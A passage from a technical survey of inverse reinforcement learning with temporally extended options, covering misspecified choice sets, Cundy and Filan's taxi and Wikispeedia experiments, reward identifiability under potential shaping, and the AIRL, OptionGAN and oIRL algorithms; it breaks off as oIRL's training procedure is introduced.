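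In a simulated test of this effect, a demonstrator crosses a grid containing lava by the best route in its choice set, and a robot infers how much the demonstrator minds lava and delay. The robot assumes that the demonstrator made a softmax choice from a different set of routes. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row below averages 24 cases. "Best route" means the best in either set.

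| Could the demonstrator take the best route? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A subset of the true one | 0.04 |
| Yes | Contains the true one and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Overlaps with the true one | −0.001 |
| No | Contains the true one and more | 0.228 |
| No | Overlaps with the true one | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These can happen when the demonstrator's choice is the worst in the robot's assumed set. The robot then infers the opposite of the truth, for instance that the demonstrator likes both lava and delay.

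If the landmark is worth nothing, the commuter example belongs in that last row. The flat learner assumes the commuter chose between the short route and the long one, but the commuter chose between the long route and staying at home. Only the long route is in both sets, and it is the worst alternative in the learner's set.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a large choice set, because that makes the disastrous kind of overlap less likely. For the commuter, this would mean adding "stay at home" to the learner's list, which would hardly help. Staying at home is so bad that softmax gives it almost no probability, so the trip would still multiply the odds by 6.1. A flat learner that considers every path through the streets already has a very large choice set, and that size is part of its problem.

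Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) argues that the basic logic of revealed preference fails when the analyst can't observe which options people had. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the choice set alone determines what people choose, so their choices carry no information about their preferences. The commuter who knows only one route is close to this extreme.

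The practical effect can be large. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the market share each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, brand K ranks first with 29 per cent when the analysis treats choice sets as observed. When the analysis allows for unobserved choice sets, K drops to fourth with 10 per cent, and the brand that had been fourth leads with 50 per cent.

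### Cundy and Filan's taxi driver

Cundy and Filan describe someone who crosses a city by choosing between a taxi and walking, without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that ignores these options could wrongly conclude that the person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan built their model to avoid this kind of error.

In the model, each longer option is a practised skill. Its policy is either deterministic or softmax with a higher rationality parameter than the one the demonstrator uses to choose between options. The demonstrator may therefore choose a poor option but will still carry it out well.

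The formal model doesn't quite match the story about the bicycle. Its option set always includes every primitive action, so the demonstrator can always build the best route one step at a time. For the commuter with a usual way, a learner using this model would multiply the odds that the commuter likes the landmark by 4.0 after each trip. That is less than the flat learner's 6.1 but far more than 1.002, the correct factor for a commuter who never thinks of the short route. That gap should be smaller in a larger world, because a step-by-step route there offers many chances to go wrong, which lowers its value to a demonstrator who makes frequent mistakes.

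Their first experiment uses the taxi problem, a standard test in which a driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks on a grid and delivers them to another. The driver receives a reward of −1 for each move, −10 for a failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and +20 for a successful delivery. The learner has to work out which cells, if any, the driver can enter without the −1 penalty, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver likes them.

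The simulated driver's options take it to particular cells near the landmarks. These options are useful but not ideal, so the driver may go slightly out of its way. A flat learner can explain the extra moves only as mistakes or as a sign that some cells along the way carry no penalty. Cundy and Filan gave both learners up to five trajectories. With more trajectories, the learner that knew the driver's options stayed confident in the true reward, while the flat learner became increasingly sure that the true reward was wrong.

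This is the commuter's problem in a richer setting, and it confirms that the error can grow with more data. It is weaker evidence that modelling options will help with real drivers, because the simulated driver behaved exactly as one of the two learners assumed. The experiment also used a single true reward, and its error bars show variation between runs of the sampling algorithm, not between drivers or rewards.

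In a second experiment, the learner wasn't given the driver's options. It gave equal prior probability to each of the roughly 700 option sets that Cundy and Filan allowed. After five trajectories from a driver with κ = 0.8, it assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward, while the flat learner assigned it less than 0.03.

So the learner needs a good idea of what kind of options the driver has, but not the exact set. Here the 16 permitted destinations included the right ones and left out the nine cells not near any landmark. Both figures also assume that the learner knows the true κ.

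### Wikispeedia

Cundy and Filan then used thousands of recorded games of Wikispeedia, played by real people. In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*, West and Leskovec (2012) had studied how the game's players navigate towards a target page. The learner is given the first few pages of a game and must predict which of two pages is the player's target. The false target is a random page that is as many clicks from the current page as the true one, so guessing is right half the time.

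In Cundy and Filan's model, each click gives a reward of −1, reaching the target gives a reward of 20, and γ = 0.9. The options lead to the pages that appear most often in the training games, starting with United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. Cundy and Filan used half of the games to choose the number of options and κ, and the other half to test predictions. They left out games in which the player used the back button, because the next move would then depend on earlier pages as well as the current one.

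The best fit had about 150 options, with κ = 0.4 for choosing between options and 3.0 for carrying them out. A typical player may therefore know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. Adding options raised the average accuracy of target prediction from 62 to 66 per cent. That is about as good as a method by West and Leskovec that compares the words on the pages, but worse than their best method, which uses hand-made features.

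The options improved the prediction of clicks far more than the prediction of targets, which matters more for reward inference. They halved the negative log-likelihood of the training games, which is like raising the probability of a typical path from one in 10,000 to one in 100. They removed roughly a tenth of the errors in predicting targets. One possible reason for the difference is that options leading to popular pages help to predict clicks whatever the target is, so this benefit cancels out when the learner compares two targets.

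It is also unclear whether the gain comes from options. According to *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025), players often start by moving to a hub, a broad article with many links, and then move through pages increasingly similar to the target. *MixedTrails* (2016) formally compared hypotheses on the Wikispeedia data and found support for this pattern. Going to a hub makes sense for a player who chooses afresh at every click but doesn't know what lies beyond the next page. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) explains that hubs offer the best chance of finding a page closer to the target.

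Cundy and Filan's flat player has no such reason to prefer hubs, because it computes values from the whole network of links. Options that lead to the most visited pages would capture a general preference for hubs as well as any skill at reaching the article on Europe. A flat model with a bonus for well-linked pages could help separate the two explanations, but Cundy and Filan didn't test one.

### Can options excuse any behaviour?

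A sceptic could object that a learner with enough freedom in which options it assumes can explain any behaviour. For any trajectory, however foolish, some option reproduces it exactly. If the learner may assume the demonstrator had this option and little else, the trajectory fits almost every reward, and the learner learns almost nothing about which one is right.

The commuter example shows that the worry is justified. Suppose the learner assigns a 10 per cent probability to the commuter knowing only the long route and 90 per cent to the commuter knowing both. One trip by the long route multiplies the odds that the commuter likes the landmark by 3.7, but the total factor falls to 2.9 after five such trips and to 1.07 after twenty. At κ = 1, even a commuter who liked the landmark and knew both routes would take the short one 27 per cent of the time, so taking the long route every time suggests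 that the commuter doesn't know another way.

In the same example, a single trip by the short route counts against the excuse, because it proves that the commuter knows that route. If the commuter knew it all along, five long walks and one short one multiply the odds by about 2,600. Some economists similarly include whatever a person has chosen before in that person's choice set. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) points out that such estimates generally need a correction that depends on how the analyst built the set.

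Prior probabilities also limit the learner's freedom to invent options. In Cundy and Filan's second taxi experiment, the likelihood of a reward is an average over all 697 permitted option sets, so a set that happens to reproduce the trajectories perfectly contributes only 1/697 of its likelihood. This limit depends on allowing only skills that drive efficiently to a sensible place. If the learner could use any policy as an option, the result would depend on the prior probability assigned to each one, and Cundy and Filan offer no general rule for assigning those probabilities.

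Held-out prediction is a more independent check. An option invented to explain one recorded path is unlikely to help predict another player's path, so the rise from 62 to 66 per cent on unseen Wikispeedia games is evidence that the options captured something real about the players. It doesn't show that the options are the right ones, because different combinations of options and rewards can predict the same behaviour. If the landmark's reward were 10, a commuter who knew both routes would take the long one almost every day, and so would a commuter who knew only that route, so predicting tomorrow's walk couldn't distinguish them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend that a learner in this position choose whatever does best under the least favourable of the rewards that still fit the data.

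### Other tests with people

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) offer a way to recognise options without knowing the reward. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, they asked people to infer the subgoals behind sequences of actions and compared their answers with a model's. In the model, behaviour is approximately efficient on the way to each subgoal, so if the whole path is inefficient, the inefficiency appears where one subgoal ends and the next begins, as when a taxi driver drives straight to work and then doubles back to the landmark. The experiment tested how observers interpret behaviour, though, and observers may see subgoals that the person acting didn't have.

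People may also make detours because they don't plan far enough ahead. The method in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) assumes a demonstrator with limited planning ability and no hierarchy of goals, and it inferred goals well from human data. This doesn't rule out options, but it means a flat learner's poor performance on human data isn't enough to show that people use them. Any test of options should include a competing model that allows for short-sighted planning.

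A later study, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), includes both an option-based learner, Option-GAIL, and models of limited foresight. It fitted the models to the behaviour of 52 people in a pedestrian task and tested them on eight maps withheld from training. The people succeeded in 51.9 per cent of their attempts on these maps. Option-GAIL, plain GAIL and behavioural cloning all succeeded less often than the people did, while the models that learned a reward succeeded more often, by 8 to 27 percentage points.

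Options therefore didn't bring imitation up to human level in this task. The result is weak evidence about whether they improve reward inference, because Option-GAIL doesn't recover a reward and none of the reward-learning models used options. A higher success rate also isn't necessarily better here. A model that succeeds much more often than the people it describes has missed some of their mistakes, and a learner needs an accurate account of those mistakes to infer what people want.

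## Which rewards can behaviour over options tell apart?

Even when a learner knows every option the demonstrator has and the exact policy over options μ, many rewards will still fit. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited behaviour data would determine the reward and, if not, which changes to the reward would leave the behaviour unchanged. More data can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by those changes. Options make the problem harder because the choice between them depends on the step rewards only through the option returns.

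### What a flat demonstrator reveals

Amin and Singh separate two causes of ambiguity. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so they are the same reward in different units. For example, adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, does not change what an optimal demonstrator does. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrator, but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

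Doubling every reward makes a softmax demonstrator's mistakes rarer, so the learner can detect the doubling if κ is known. Otherwise, it can recover only the product of κ and the reward, because halving κ would cancel the doubling.

Potential shaping causes a larger ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards along any path, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

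For softmax demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit. They assume the maximum-entropy version of softmax choice, in which values include the entropy of future choices. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and for any function V of the state, exactly one reward produces that policy with V as its value function:

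r(s,a) = (1/κ) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and a learner that knows κ, γ and the transition probabilities. With ten states and four actions, the learner has 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves ten free numbers, one value per state. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

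If two rewards fit the same policy, they differ by potential shaping, and the potential is the difference between their value functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for rewards that may also depend on the next state. For such rewards, softmax behaviour determines only the average reward over the next states an action might lead to, up to potential shaping. Their result also covers demonstrators whose softmax choices use optimal values. A learner that sees trajectories instead of the whole policy learns nothing about the rewards for steps the demonstrator can never reach.

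### The same result for option returns

Cao and colleagues' argument carries over to options with few changes, although the version that follows is an adaptation and not a published result. The demonstrator's value function satisfies

V(s) = (1/κ) log Σ exp(κQ(s,ω)), summed over the options available in s,

and the demonstrator starts option ω with probability μ(ω|s) = exp(κ(Q(s,ω) − V(s))). Taking logarithms and replacing Q(s,ω) with R(s,ω) + E[γ^k V(s′)] gives

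R(s,ω) = (1/κ) log μ(ω|s) + V(s) − E[γ^k V(s′)].

Every V is allowed, because we can choose any V and define R by this formula. For each option, exp(κQ(s,ω)) then equals μ(ω|s) exp(κV(s)). The probabilities sum to one, so V satisfies its own equation and softmax choice reproduces μ. No other value function fits the same R. If two did, and their largest difference was d, the right-hand sides of their equations would differ by at most γd, because every option lasts at least one step. The two sides of each equation are equal, so d can't exceed γd and must be zero.

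In an invented example with κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, someone at home chooses a two-step trip to a café 75 per cent of the time and a three-step trip to a park 25 per cent of the time. If V is zero everywhere, the trips have returns of −0.29 and −1.39, so the trip to the park is slightly worse. If V is 10 at the park and zero elsewhere, the park trip has a return of −8.68, which describes someone who strongly dislikes the trip but highly values what follows. Both sets of rewards produce the same choice probabilities.

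When two options start in the same state, end in the same state and take the same time, V cancels. The difference in their returns is then 1/κ times the log of the ratio of their probabilities, which the learner can calculate directly from the behaviour. If both trips had led to the park in three steps, the one chosen 75 per cent of the time would have had a return 1.10 higher.

Potential shaping of the step rewards remains undetectable. Over an option that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_k, shaping adds

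(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^kΦ(s_k) − Φ(s₀).

If γ = 0.9 and the potentials along a three-step option are 2, 5, 1 and 4, shaping adds 2.5, −4.1 and 2.6 to the three rewards. The discounted total is 0.916, or 0.729 × 4 − 2. As with option values, the discount on the final potential has to be γ^k, not γ. The formula for R gives the same change in the option return when V falls by Φ in every state. Shaping leaves μ unchanged for every option set, so watching someone with different options in the same environment doesn't reveal it.

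### From option returns to step rewards

Even the exact return of every option might not determine the step rewards, since different step rewards can add up to the same return. The weight of r(s,a) in the sum for an option is the expected discounted number of times the option takes action a in state s.

Suppose an option always crosses cell c1 and then cell c2, the demonstrator makes no choice in either, and the reward depends only on the cell. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 at c1 lowers the option's return as much as a penalty of 1/0.9 (about 1.11) at c2, because the penalty at c2 is discounted by one more step. The demonstrator makes the same choices in both cases.

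The difference matters to a learner that can leave at c1. Suppose c1 has an exit to a side street that rejoins the route after c2, takes the same number of steps and carries a penalty of 0.5. The table gives the value of each path from c1, counting only these penalties.

| Where the cost is | Continue through c2 | Take the side street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at c1 | −1 | −1.45 |
| 1.11 at c2 | −1 | −0.45 |

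The learner should continue if the penalty is at c1, because it has already incurred it, and turn off if the penalty is at c2. The demonstrator with the option never makes this choice, so its behaviour does not reveal where the penalty is. A flat demonstrator's behaviour would have, because at κ = 1 it would continue through c2 61 per cent of the time if the penalty were at c1 and 37 per cent if it were at c2.

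Cao and colleagues use the same exchange to show when a reward that depends only on the state can't be recovered from a flat demonstrator. Trading c in one set of states for c/γ in the next leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged if every move from the first set leads to the second and every move into the second comes from the first. Options can create this pattern in the demonstrator's moves even where the streets have exits. If the reward may also depend on the action, the learner can infer even less, because the demonstrator never turns off at c1 and its behaviour doesn't limit what the reward for turning off there could be.

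Two step rewards produce the same μ if and only if they differ by potential shaping plus a change whose expected discounted total is zero over every option the demonstrator might start. By the formula for R, the option returns of two such rewards can differ only by D(s) − E[γ^k D(s′)], where D is the difference between their value functions. Shaping accounts for all of this difference, so the rest of the change in step reward must add nothing to any option return. In a corridor of ten cells that the demonstrator always crosses from end to end with one option, this leaves nine free numbers.

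If every primitive action is also in the option set, the extra ambiguity disappears. The return of a one-step option is a step reward, so a reward change that adds nothing to any option's return must be zero. With unlimited data, Cundy and Filan's demonstrator therefore reveals as much as a flat one. With real data, evidence about c1 comes only when the demonstrator reaches it while not partway through a longer option, which may be rare. The learner also needs to know μ, which is harder to establish if the recordings have no option labels.

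Option-wise rewards are harder to identify than a single step reward. Suppose one option crosses c1 and then c2, and another crosses them in the opposite order. If both options share a step reward of x at c1 and y at c2, their returns are x + 0.9y and y + 0.9x. A learner that knew both returns could solve for x and y, although an error of 0.1 in one return would change one of the rewards by 0.53. If each option has its own rewards, there are four unknowns but still only two equations.

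A single step reward also has consequences that the learner can test. Suppose option A goes one step from s₀ to s₁, option B goes one step from s₁ to s₂, and option C does both. The return of C must equal the return of A plus γ times the return of B. Substituting the formula for each return makes V cancel and leaves

μ(C|s₀) = μ(A|s₀) × μ(B|s₁)^γ.

If the demonstrator starts A and B half the time each and γ = 0.9, it should start C 27 per cent of the time. A very different figure would show that the model is wrong somewhere. A learner with option-wise rewards can't detect such an error this way, because it can assign C any return. Neither can a flat learner that uses only how often each action occurs in each state. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, some reward fits those frequencies perfectly, even if the demonstrator never made the choices that the learner attributes to it.

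### Which constants are harmless?

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to the reward at every step does not change the demonstrator's choices, because the value of every option rises by c/(1 − γ), however the demonstrator divides the time into options. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a five-step option gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵)/(1 − 0.9) = 2.05 while it runs and 0.9⁵ × 5 = 2.95 from the steps after it, for a total of 5. A one-step option gains 0.5 while it runs and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 afterwards, which is also 5.

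In a task that ends, the same change can remove or even reverse a preference for speed. For the commuter who chose between a route worth −4 and one worth −2, adding 1 to the reward for every step makes both worth zero and raises the probability of the long route from 0.119 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues' definition of potential shaping excludes this case because it requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, whereas adding a constant c per step corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including terminal ones.

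Adding the same constant to the return of every option can change behaviour, even in an endless task. Suppose a demonstrator keeps returning to the same place, where it chooses between a one-step errand and a five-step errand, and all rewards are zero. If we add 0.5 to both option returns, always choosing the short errand yields 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 5, while always choosing the long one yields 0.5 every fifth step, for a total of 1.22. In Cundy and Filan's version of softmax choice, at κ = 1, the share of short errands rises from 50 to 69 per cent. A program that normalises option returns by subtracting their average makes this kind of change.

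Amin and Singh's proof for primitive actions shows where the difference comes from. It works because every action passes a constant on to the next step with the same discount, γ. An option's discount is E[γ^k], which varies between options, so the constants no longer cancel.

Maximum-entropy softmax choice has its own bonus per decision, because a demonstrator who makes more choices collects more entropy. In the errand example with all rewards at zero and κ = 1, this demonstrator picks the short errand 73 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for Cundy and Filan's demonstrator, whose values don't include entropy. A learner that assumes Cundy and Filan's version but watches a maximum-entropy demonstrator would wrongly infer that the demonstrator dislikes the long errand. With primitive actions, every choice lasts one step, so the bonus can't favour shorter ones.

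The ambiguity is no larger in Cundy and Filan's version, which adds H(s)/κ to the formula for R(s,ω), where H(s) is the entropy of the choice in s. The learner can calculate H(s) from μ, so each decision state still has one free number.

Adding a constant that differs between options does the most direct damage. If an algorithm adds 0.5 per step to the option-wise reward of the five-step errand and nothing to the other, that errand's return rises by 2.05. With κ = 1 and later values held fixed, this multiplies the odds of choosing it by 7.7. Comparing options therefore requires their rewards to share a common zero, even though each option-wise reward may look reasonable on its own.

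### Optimal demonstrators

An optimal demonstrator reveals less than a softmax one because it makes no mistakes. The frequency of each mistake shows how much worse the alternative was, whereas perfect behaviour shows only that the alternative was no better. Skalse and colleagues characterise the rewards that share a given set of optimal actions. One may choose any value function Ψ, provided that the optimal actions achieve it exactly and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. For options, the corresponding condition is

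R(s,ω) + E[γ^k Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality only for the options that are optimal in s.

For a flat demonstrator, Amin and Singh write the constraints as linear inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. For an option-based demonstrator, there is one for each decision state and alternative option. If the option set leaves out some primitive actions, these inequalities are weaker, because the best policy over those options can be worse than the best policy overall.

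Imposing the flat inequalities can exclude the true reward. Suppose the commuter who knows only the long route gets value x from the landmark, so the trip is worth x − 4, while staying at home is worth −10. If the trip is optimal among the commuter's options, then x − 4 ≥ −10, so x is at least −6. A flat learner also requires the trip to be worth at least as much as the short route, which is worth −2. This gives x − 4 ≥ −2, so x is at least 2. If the commuter doesn't care about the landmark, the true value of x is zero, which the flat learner has ruled out.

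A learner that doesn't know the options could instead weaken the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli list the rewards compatible with several kinds of demonstrator, including one whose return is within some amount t of the best possible. A limited option set produces this kind of shortfall. For the commuter, t = 2 gives x ≥ 0, which includes the true value. But choosing t requires some idea of how much return the demonstrator loses by being limited to its options, and a larger t rules out fewer rewards.

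### What would restore identification?

With a softmax demonstrator, two ambiguities remain: reward can be redistributed within an option, or changed by potential shaping, without affecting behaviour over options. Evidence that resolves one often doesn't help resolve the other.

Redistribution goes away if the demonstrator responds to the reward while carrying out the option. If π_ω is a softmax choice that takes into account everything up to the option's end and beyond, each step satisfies

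r(s,a) = (1/κ) log π_ω(a|s) + V_ω(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) U_ω(s′).

Here V_ω is the value of being partway through ω, and U_ω(s′) is the value of arriving in s′ before knowing whether ω will end there. The demonstrator's choice at c1 would now show whether the cost lay ahead. Choices still can't reveal shaping, because lowering all the values by Φ(s) leaves every choice unchanged. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on reward-driven behaviour of this kind. Its algorithm derives one set of linear constraints from the option policies and another from the termination functions, and keeps the candidate rewards that satisfy both. If the options are fixed skills, as in Cundy and Filan's model, applying these constraints would mean treating habits as preferences.

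The ambiguity from shaping can also disappear if an option has a deadline and the demonstrator cares only about reward collected before it. Cao and colleagues study a flat demonstrator with a fixed horizon, a reward that doesn't change over time and a final reward that the learner knows. The demonstrator's behaviour changes as the end approaches, which helps to separate immediate from later rewards. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if every state is reachable at a common time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. In their three-state example, which has loops of two and three steps, a horizon of seven steps is enough. If all loops had an even number of steps, an extra reward of c in one state could still be cancelled by a loss of c/γ in the next. The theorem should apply to an option with a timer, provided that the learner knows the deadline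 and how much the demonstrator values the state where the option ends.

If an option sometimes stops after c1, its return is still a single weighted sum of the costs at c1 and c2, so the variation in length does not by itself tell the two costs apart. Stopping there helps because it makes c1 a decision point. If the demonstrator could then take the side street, their choice would show whether the cost was at c2. Different options that stop in different places can also help, because they weight the same step rewards differently.

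Demonstrators with different discount factors help with both ambiguities. Cao and colleagues prove that two flat demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities identify that reward up to a constant, if their environments differ enough in a precise sense. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns that condition into a test of a matrix's rank, which a program can compute. When only the discount factor differs, the test depends on whether the actions have sufficiently different effects on the next state.

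Two discount factors may not be enough to identify the rewards when demonstrators choose options. In the corridor example, suppose the demonstrator can also choose a free route with the same start, end and duration, and κ = 1. At γ = 0.9, the odds of choosing the corridor are 0.37 to 1 whether the cost is 1 at c1 or 1.11 at c2. At γ = 0.5, they are 0.37 to 1 in the first case and 0.57 to 1 in the second, so observing a second demonstrator with this discount factor distinguishes the two cases. But a corridor of ten cells has ten unknown costs, and each discount factor gives one equation, so recovering them all would take ten demonstrators with different discount factors. Cao and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to option returns, because two demonstrators with the same step rewards but different discount factors have different option returns.

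Observing behaviour in different environments can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping if the reward depends only on the state and action. Shaping then adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward. Because this expectation depends on the transition probabilities, the same addition is generally not shaping in an environment where those probabilities differ. If the reward may also depend on the next state, shaping remains undetectable in every environment with the same discount factor. A demonstrator may also learn new options in a new environment. Unless the learner knows which options the demonstrator has in each environment, it can't tell whether the behaviour changed because of the environment or because of the options.

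Some parts of the reward remain hidden however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that evolves regardless of everything else. Suppose a commuter receives an extra reward at every step on rainy days. No choice changes how much rain falls, so in an endless task the extra reward adds the same amount to every choice. The same is true of options, since the commuter receives the extra reward at each rainy step whichever option is running.

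Asking people to compare fragments of behaviour could reveal more about their rewards than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible fragments, of any length, determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people make softmax comparisons with a known κ. Someone who compared one step through c1 with one step through c2 would provide the information that an option hides.

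### Is there a published theorem for options?

A search of the machine learning and economics literature found no published theorem on identifiability for semi-Markov decision processes or for choices among options, though one may exist. *oIRL* has a recovery theorem for its option-wise rewards, but that theorem concerns what a particular algorithm learns.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) provides a general framework in which such a theorem could be stated. It defines a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies, and studies which rewards that function maps to the same policy. Replacing the policy with a policy over options gives this section's question, at least for a reward that doesn't switch or depend on history.

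Economists study a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, in which they infer payoffs from a sequence of decisions. Their counts agree with those above. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) finds that a model with J states and an unknown discount factor has J + 1 more unknowns than equations. J of these match the free value in each state, and the other is the discount factor. *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Chou, Ridder and Shi, 2025) allows the model to change over time and identifies payoffs when a linear system satisfies a testable rank condition.

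The closest result is in a model where time passes between decisions. One example in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) is a bus company manager who decides when to replace an engine. Opportunities to decide arrive at random, and running costs accumulate in between. With K levels of mileage, there are 2K more unknowns than equations. K of the extra unknowns are again the values of the states. The other K arise because the analyst can't see when the manager considered a replacement and decided against it. A learner without option labels has the same difficulty when an option ends and the demonstrator immediately starts it again.

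Blevins uses extra assumptions to identify the model. With 90 mileage levels, the model needs 180 independent restrictions. Assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage provides 89, and assuming that opportunities arrive at a constant rate provides another 89, so two more are needed.

The theorem doesn't cover options because the manager's choice takes effect at once, and the wait until the next opportunity to decide depends on the bus's state. By contrast, someone who starts an option also chooses how long to wait before deciding again. The manager may also get an opportunity at any mileage where the arrival rate is positive, as with an option that can end in any cell of the corridor.

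## How do algorithms learn a reward for each option, and is it the true one?

Rewards for each option are harder to identify than a single step reward, but several algorithms learn them. Most train a policy against a discriminator, and one infers the reward from the demonstrator's own options. *oIRL* makes the strongest claim, that each option's learned reward equals the true one plus a constant.

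### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a discriminator built around a function f(s,a). When training is complete and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, f(s,a) equals log π(a|s), the log of the demonstrator's probability of taking action a in state s. AIRL assumes a maximum-entropy demonstrator with κ = 1, for which log π(a|s) equals the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

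An agent that receives f as its reward will behave like the demonstrator, but only while the environment stays the same. In an invented example, a person moves between a cold room, worth 0 per step, and a warm room, worth 1 per step. One button keeps them in the same room and the other moves them. At γ = 0.9, in either room, they press the button that leads to the warm room 71 per cent of the time, so f is log 0.71 = −0.34 for that button and log 0.29 = −1.24 for the other. If the two buttons swapped functions, an agent that maximised f would press the same button in each room as before and end up staying in the cold room.

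Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term with potential h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In the example, f is 0.9 higher for moves that end in the warm room than for moves that end in the cold one. Only γh(s′) depends on where a move ends, so h must be 1 higher in the warm room. The starting room makes no difference to f, so g(s) − h(s) is the same in both rooms and g must also be 1 higher in the warm room. This is the true difference in reward, and an agent using g as its reward would still go to the warm room after the buttons were swapped.

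The same argument proves more generally that if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, a fully trained AIRL learner finds g equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h equal to the demonstrator's value function plus a constant. The environment must also satisfy Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect every pair of states. A grid in which every move goes to a neighbouring cell fails this condition, because the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard and no cell leads to both colours. The grid meets the condition if the agent can also stay where it is.

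Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that isn't limited to deterministic environments. They claim that, under the same condition, any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's policy works in every other environment too. The claim is false in some random environments. Suppose both buttons sent the person to a room chosen by a coin toss. The two rooms would still be linked, but the person would press the buttons equally often whatever the rooms were worth, so every state-only reward would explain their behaviour. The proof assumes that if two actions lead to the same average potential, all the states they might lead to have the same potential.

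Fu and colleagues tested recovery directly in small, randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead.

A state-only reward works less well when demonstrators also care about their actions. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. Part of the gap may come from a penalty for effort, which is common in such tasks and depends on the action. On the other three benchmark tasks, the state-only version came much closer to the unrestricted one.

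### OptionGAN

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, gave each option a reward as well as a policy. They wanted to learn from demonstrations that were recorded in varied settings and might not all fit one reward function. Their method builds on GAIL rather than AIRL, and its discriminators take only states as input.

Each option has its own discriminator, which estimates the probability that a state came from the demonstrator. The reward in a state is the average of these estimates, weighted by the policy over options μ. The learner updates μ together with the discriminators, and the loss in each state is

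Σ μ(ω|s) × (loss of ω's discriminator in s), summed over options, plus some penalty terms.

Minimizing this loss shifts μ towards the option whose discriminator best separates the demonstrator's states from the learner's. OptionGAN therefore chooses options by how well their discriminators classify, whereas the demonstrators in the previous sections choose them by value. The learned μ is thus weak evidence of which option a demonstrator would consider worth more.

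The weights did become almost all-or-nothing, with 98.7 per cent of them within 0.001 of either 0 or 1 over 40 training runs. The penalties also push the learner to use the options evenly, which can hurt its performance. With four options on the Hopper task and a weaker version of this penalty, the learner stopped using two of the options and performed better.

OptionGAN offers limited evidence about choices that last many steps, because every option ends after one step. Henderson and colleagues report that the learner still tended to stay with one option for several steps, but the model doesn't require this. OptionGAN also shares a limitation with GAIL, because its rewards become the same everywhere if the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly.

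Options improved the learner's scores on some tasks. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 3,616 with four options and 3,213 without them. On Hopper and Walker2d, the difference was within the margin of error. On a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid runs towards a moving target, it scored 2,114 with four options and 1,455 without them, but the standard errors were 863 and 568.

### How oIRL learns

*oIRL* replaces OptionGAN's discriminators with AIRL's, so that each option ω has a function f_ω with its own reward term:

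f_ω(s,a,s′) = g_ω(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the learner's estimate of the value of choosing an option in s. Options can last many steps, and the learner has to discover them as it trains. Each round of training goes as follows:

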